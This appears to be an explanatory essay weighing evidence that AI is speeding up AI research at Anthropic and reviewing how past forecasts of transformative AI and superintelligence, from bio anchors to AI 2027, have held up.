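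Evidence from unreleased models strengthens the case. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with progress continuing at the old rate afterward. The newer internal models are hard to fit to that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

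METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's help the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one.

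In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

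Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" before publication to keep confidential information from other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either. Anthropic could have an interest in looking either fast or safe, so it matters that METR drew the conclusions itself.

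A comparison of two Anthropic documents suggests that the company publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it said publicly that there was a speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and admitted that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

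### From twice as fast to superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a doubled pace implies a much larger change in researchers' work.

1. Capability depends on effective compute, which grows through more training compute as well as better recipes. If the two used to contribute equally and only recipes have sped up, recipes must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
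2. Finding better recipes takes labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute has not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the acceleration, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Holding the new pace for several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

Kwa's figure of 3.5 times for a doubling is lower mainly because it covers only the speed of research and doesn't account for training compute growing at its old rate or ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra's figure is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but it depends heavily on the measured acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same first two steps give a labour gain of only about 3.2 times.

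Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, and concludes that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Simple arithmetic shows how compounding can produce a date that close. Working at twice its old pace, Anthropic has made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that three months, then six weeks, and so on forever, with all these periods adding up to one year.

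This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that each block of progress doubles the pace. Cotra's own third step is a reason to doubt that assumption, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace. Anthropic's data cover only one change of pace, so they can't show whether the pace will change again after a similar amount of progress. But forecasters who dismissed any acceleration have also done badly. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

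### One speed-up arriving at two laboratories

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the change at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, separates the industry's capability record by laboratory. The doubling of the ECI's slope in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the trend was close to linear before and after. If AI-assisted research had added a further doubling to the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each laboratory has sped up only once.

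On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale RL about a year after OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon that began at about the same time, in October 2024, and also fits the arrival of reasoning models.

The argument explains why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, whose models had already sped up during the earlier period. It is also consistent with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It fits the timing less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its slope changed. Anthropic may have scaled up RL only later, but there isn't enough public information to tell. METR saw internal data on RL and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, so nostalgebraist's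 account can be right only if METR misread data that outsiders can't examine.

Others have tried to distinguish a one-time jump in capability from a faster rate of progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Mythos might be a fluke, catch-up, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Its price, about five times higher, suggested a much larger model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted it quite well. There could have been both a jump and a faster rate, since a larger model raises capability once, while AI assistance would also raise the rate of progress.

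Anthropic's chart of 4 December shows its latest internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. Seth Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that this gap is about the same as the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and a commenter calculated that the new model was on trend. The faster pace has therefore continued, but this model is not evidence of further acceleration.

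### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous AI researchers. On a scale where the loop sustains itself at r = 1, this puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. Each doubling of efficiency would then take at least 16 times as long as the one before, unless more chips or people made up the difference.

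Naam argues that agents do much worse in real research than on benchmarks, that large increases in AI activity yield much smaller increases in progress, and that each further step takes exponentially more resources. Laboratories may therefore need better AI just to maintain their current pace. Cotra makes a similar point about ideas getting harder to find, so the two disagree more about how strong this effect is than about how it works.

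METR's study, published six weeks later, weakens Naam's claim that the data showed no sign of acceleration, but it doesn't refute the claim about the loop. Progress can double in speed while r is well below 1, because AI labour is being added to human labour and to compute that is still growing. The faster pace would last only as long as those additions kept growing fast enough. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

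Grendel1209 regards OpenAI's figures as evidence against METR's conclusion. Code per researcher at OpenAI rose steeply, much as it did at Anthropic, but experiments per researcher did not. If the two companies use AI in similar ways, OpenAI should have shown a comparable gain.

### What to look for in 2027

The AECI offers the most direct test of the rival accounts. dprkay puts METR's new trend at 29 points a year, which would make the old trend about 15. From a starting score of 186.3 in November 2026, the accounts imply roughly the following scores for Anthropic's best internal model.

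| What happens to the slope | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 194 | 202 |
| Stays at the new rate | 201 | 215 |
| Doubles again over the year | 204 | 228 |

A return to the old rate would suggest that Mythos and better RL had caused a temporary speedup. A steady new rate would match nostalgebraist's prediction, while Cotra's extrapolation requires progress at least as fast as in the last row. After six months, a constant slope and a compounding one differ by only about 3 points, which the uncertainty in a single model's score could hide. The difference grows to 13 points after a year, but benchmarks may be too saturated by then to show it clearly. Kinniment and colleagues already find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

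A steeper line would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Training compute would have to grow no faster than before, and the change should also appear at other laboratories whose researchers use equally capable agents. OpenAI is the best place to look because it already had its speed-up from RL in 2024, so a second break in its capability scores would be hard to attribute to RL. Its models' loss has fallen faster since early 2026, but a backlog of delayed pretraining work could explain that.

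Laboratories could test the loop more directly by publishing each quarter how much less compute their newest training recipe needs to match the previous one at a fixed scale. If researchers' output keeps doubling while those gains stay constant, the extra labour is going into harder problems and progress isn't compounding. If the gains grow without faster growth in staff or experimental compute, the loop is getting stronger.

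An experiment could measure AI's contribution to research progress without waiting for a trend to emerge. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest internal model and others the model from six months earlier, then compare how much compute their improvements saved. According to Kwa, METR could not run a trial that took AI away completely because developers were too attached to using it. Teams might object less to using a slightly older model.

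## Forecasts of superintelligence and their record

To predict a date from these trends, a forecaster has to choose a level of ability, estimate how far today's models are from it, and extend a trend to that level. The best-known forecasts use different levels, most of them short of superintelligence. Enough of their intermediate predictions can now be checked to show which of these steps forecasters do well.

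### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra warned in the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were still changing.

Cotra estimated the compute requirement from biological comparisons, called anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Cotra then projected spending on training, the price of computation and the efficiency of training recipes, and arrived at about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about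 2050, as Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

The blogger Scott Alexander compared these projections with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Spending and prices were close to the forecast, but Cotra had expected recipes to become about 30% more efficient each year, and by Epoch AI's figures the gain was about 200%. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 classifier halved every 16 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate partly because nobody could optimise directly for an ability that no model yet had. She wrote that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other. Alexander thinks the study was a poor guide because matching a 2012 classifier is an easy target, and methods improve faster at the frontier.

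Alexander estimates that the model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. If the growth rate is constant, the date depends heavily on that rate.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 10¹²-fold | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 years | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 years | 2032 |

The first rate is the one that *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives for Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Alexander gives 3.6 as the rate both forecasters expected, and 10.7 as the actual one. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it predicted 2030. (Even the corrected rate is uncertain, since studies of recipe gains range from 1.6 times a year to 60.)

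An error in the anchors would have mattered less. A requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 would move the date by about three years at the fastest rate in the table and seven and a half at the slowest.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the anchors were unsound whatever result they gave. Nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, and their number has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. Multiplying five rough guesses, each off by a factor of two, typically gives an answer off by a factor of about 4.6, but one meaningless guess makes the product meaningless. Alexander's defence is that the dates barely change if one keeps only the anchor for a human brain doing tasks of hours to days. This shows that the worms had little effect on the forecast, but nobody can check whether the brain is the right comparison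 until such an AI exists.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) on the progress of earlier models rather than on biology. He judged that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He added gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a chatbot use tools and work as an agent. From all three he projected another jump of the same size by 2027, and he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

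Genewein and colleagues also multiply the growth factors in this way, a method they credit to Aschenbrenner. Their annual factors are 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for training compute was somewhat too high. He projected growth of half an order of magnitude a year. Starting from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that rate gives 1.4 × 10²⁷ by now, nearly three times the largest known run. He was right that models would become agents, and RL and longer reasoning made up for much of the missing compute. His deadline for the automated researcher is still a year away. The weakest part of his argument is the comparison of models to students of different ages, because no scaling law measures how far a good student is from being a good researcher.

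### AI 2027 and its grades

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote their forecast, *AI 2027*, as a story with dates and numbers that readers could check. They extended the trend in METR's time horizons until AI could do all the coding at a leading company, then assumed that AIs doing research would greatly speed up progress. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

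*AI 2027* later included a note that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year and that their medians were later. A forecast's median can be later than its most likely year because the date could be decades later but can't be much earlier. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

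| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Company valuations of $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version one scores. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team had published, which contained an error.

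By August, with more data, the team estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also list some clear misses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. China had not merged its AI projects, laboratories' security was weaker than in the scenario, and public attention to AI had not grown, at least on the survey they had chosen.

Scoring a forecast by its pace means assuming that events are following the predicted route and only the speed is wrong. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final year would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

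### A year of revisions

The same group, the AI Futures Project, has rebuilt its model and revised its dates several times since. It forecasts three milestones before superintelligence:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI that a leading company would keep even if the price were losing all its human software engineers.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is the equivalent for research. The company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
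- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding, its "Automated Coder" milestone, three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before reaching that milestone. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of Claude Opus 4.6.

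In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. If the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate, then

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target − 1)/(present − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The table shows how the date changes with other values from the update.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Target | Automated Coder arrives |
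|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The present speed-up matters most. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, a figure from a METR trial, as roughly a lower bound on it.

Kokotajlo also found that estimates based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because he had chosen the parameters for all three. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

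The forecast moved again three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's study of Anthropic to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. In *AI 2027*, that level of acceleration comes five months later.

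In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher was around the end of 2028. He and his coauthors now all expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some of their medians for that milestone fall before the end of 2027 and others after.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
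|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

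The five forecasts are not independent, since several draw on the same company's staff estimates and on METR's study of that company. The last method also relies on the few matching simulations, which were very unlikely under the model. This may mean that the model is built wrongly, in which case those simulations are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

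Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR studied progress in AI research, so its result is weak evidence of how quickly an automated AI researcher would lead to an AI that beats experts at everything else. That step might need data from fields where results are slow to arrive or hard to judge. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers extra computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

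Tadepalli also doubts the staff estimates. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself, but it is still far below seven.

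Others have partly shifted their views. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Predictions of a slowdown

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws were only observations, that returns might already be diminishing, and that larger networks would still make things up unless developers combined them with symbolic reasoning. Loss kept falling with scale, and a year later GPT-4's loss matched what OpenAI had predicted from much smaller models. Marcus was right that false statements would persist, and today's agents do rely on conventional software such as code interpreters. But he gave no score or date that could be used to test whether deep learning had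 hit a wall.

He did better with a prediction that had both. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and scores such predictions, marks this one as correct.

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that gains from pretraining were fading. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI's loss record, nearly flat in that period, now supports those reports. But reasoning models were already raising capability faster, so readers who inferred that AI as a whole was slowing were wrong. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall quickly again in 2026.

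Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and an age of research was returning, now with very large computers. He meant that more of the same would no longer be enough, not that scaling had stopped working. The following year fits that fairly well, if OpenAI's loss fell because it applied two years of research in larger runs. This doesn't show that scale has become less important, since the larger runs also contributed. Sutskever also expected AI that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years, which means 2030 at the earliest.

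Most of the predictions for 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI progress, though people who publish short-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect rapid progress. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by 2025. Anthropic forecast systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, which is only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely.

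In 2026, forecasts began to underestimate progress instead. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments for time horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. He then expected horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028, which implies one week in mid-2027. GPT-6 Astra reached one week by November 2026, about eight months early.

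### Four routes in the DeepMind paper

*From AGI to ASI* gives no date for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as matching the median person on most intellectual tasks. In their definition, a superintelligence must beat experts who are limited to 2010 technology, because without that limit people could match it at any task by first building a superintelligence of their own. They also consider a stricter definition, under which adding a large group of people to the system would no longer improve its results.

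The paper describes four routes from one level to the other, which could run in parallel.

| Route | How it would work | What could stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data, and millions of faster copies | Scarce text, shrinking returns, and problems that extra computation barely helps with |
| New paradigms | New designs or training methods, perhaps with far better use of data or energy | Nobody can schedule a discovery, and each new design may bring its own bottlenecks |
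| Collectives of agents | Many AIs divide up work as a company does, or trade in a market | Near-identical copies may add little to one another, and bad influence can spread through the group |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves the software, hardware and data behind its successors | Each advance may take more research than the last |

Only scaling has a long enough record to fit a forecast to. But the paper also reports fairly broad agreement that today's approach, in which a model is pretrained, tuned and then used with fixed weights, won't reach even human level without additions. The missing abilities include learning continuously, remembering without a length limit and making reliable decisions in changing surroundings. Researchers are working on most of these, so the gap may close soon, but a compute trend can't be used to predict when.

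The long-run result of recursive improvement depends on whether AI's research effort grows faster than discoveries get harder, and that difference is hardest to measure at the start. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that a median date may not be much use for decisions.

### What the dates rest on

Forecasters have been most accurate about money and hardware and least accurate about research. Cotra largely anticipated the growth in spending, and *AI 2027* came close on revenue. In research, forecasters misjudged first how fast recipes would improve and then how much AI would help improve them. These research errors also distort a forecast date the most, because they change a growth rate that compounds every year.

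Forecast dates also depend on the threshold chosen. With Lifland's median parameters from December 2025, Taylor's collection shows the model reaching the Automated Coder in May 2031, the Superhuman AI Researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034. A forecaster could therefore give dates three years apart with the same model and parameters. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threshold that requires 1,000 times more of it will be reached three years later, or about nine years later if growth has slowed to 2.1-fold a year by then.

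Scaling evidence supports the expectation that more effective compute will keep producing better models. Cotra and Aschenbrenner each picked a threshold by analogy, Cotra with a brain and Aschenbrenner with a schoolchild, and growth in effective compute then determined the date. The forecast for 2027 depends less on scaling and more on one estimate of how fast one company's research is moving. That estimate was the largest single reason the forecast date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved about a year earlier between August and November.
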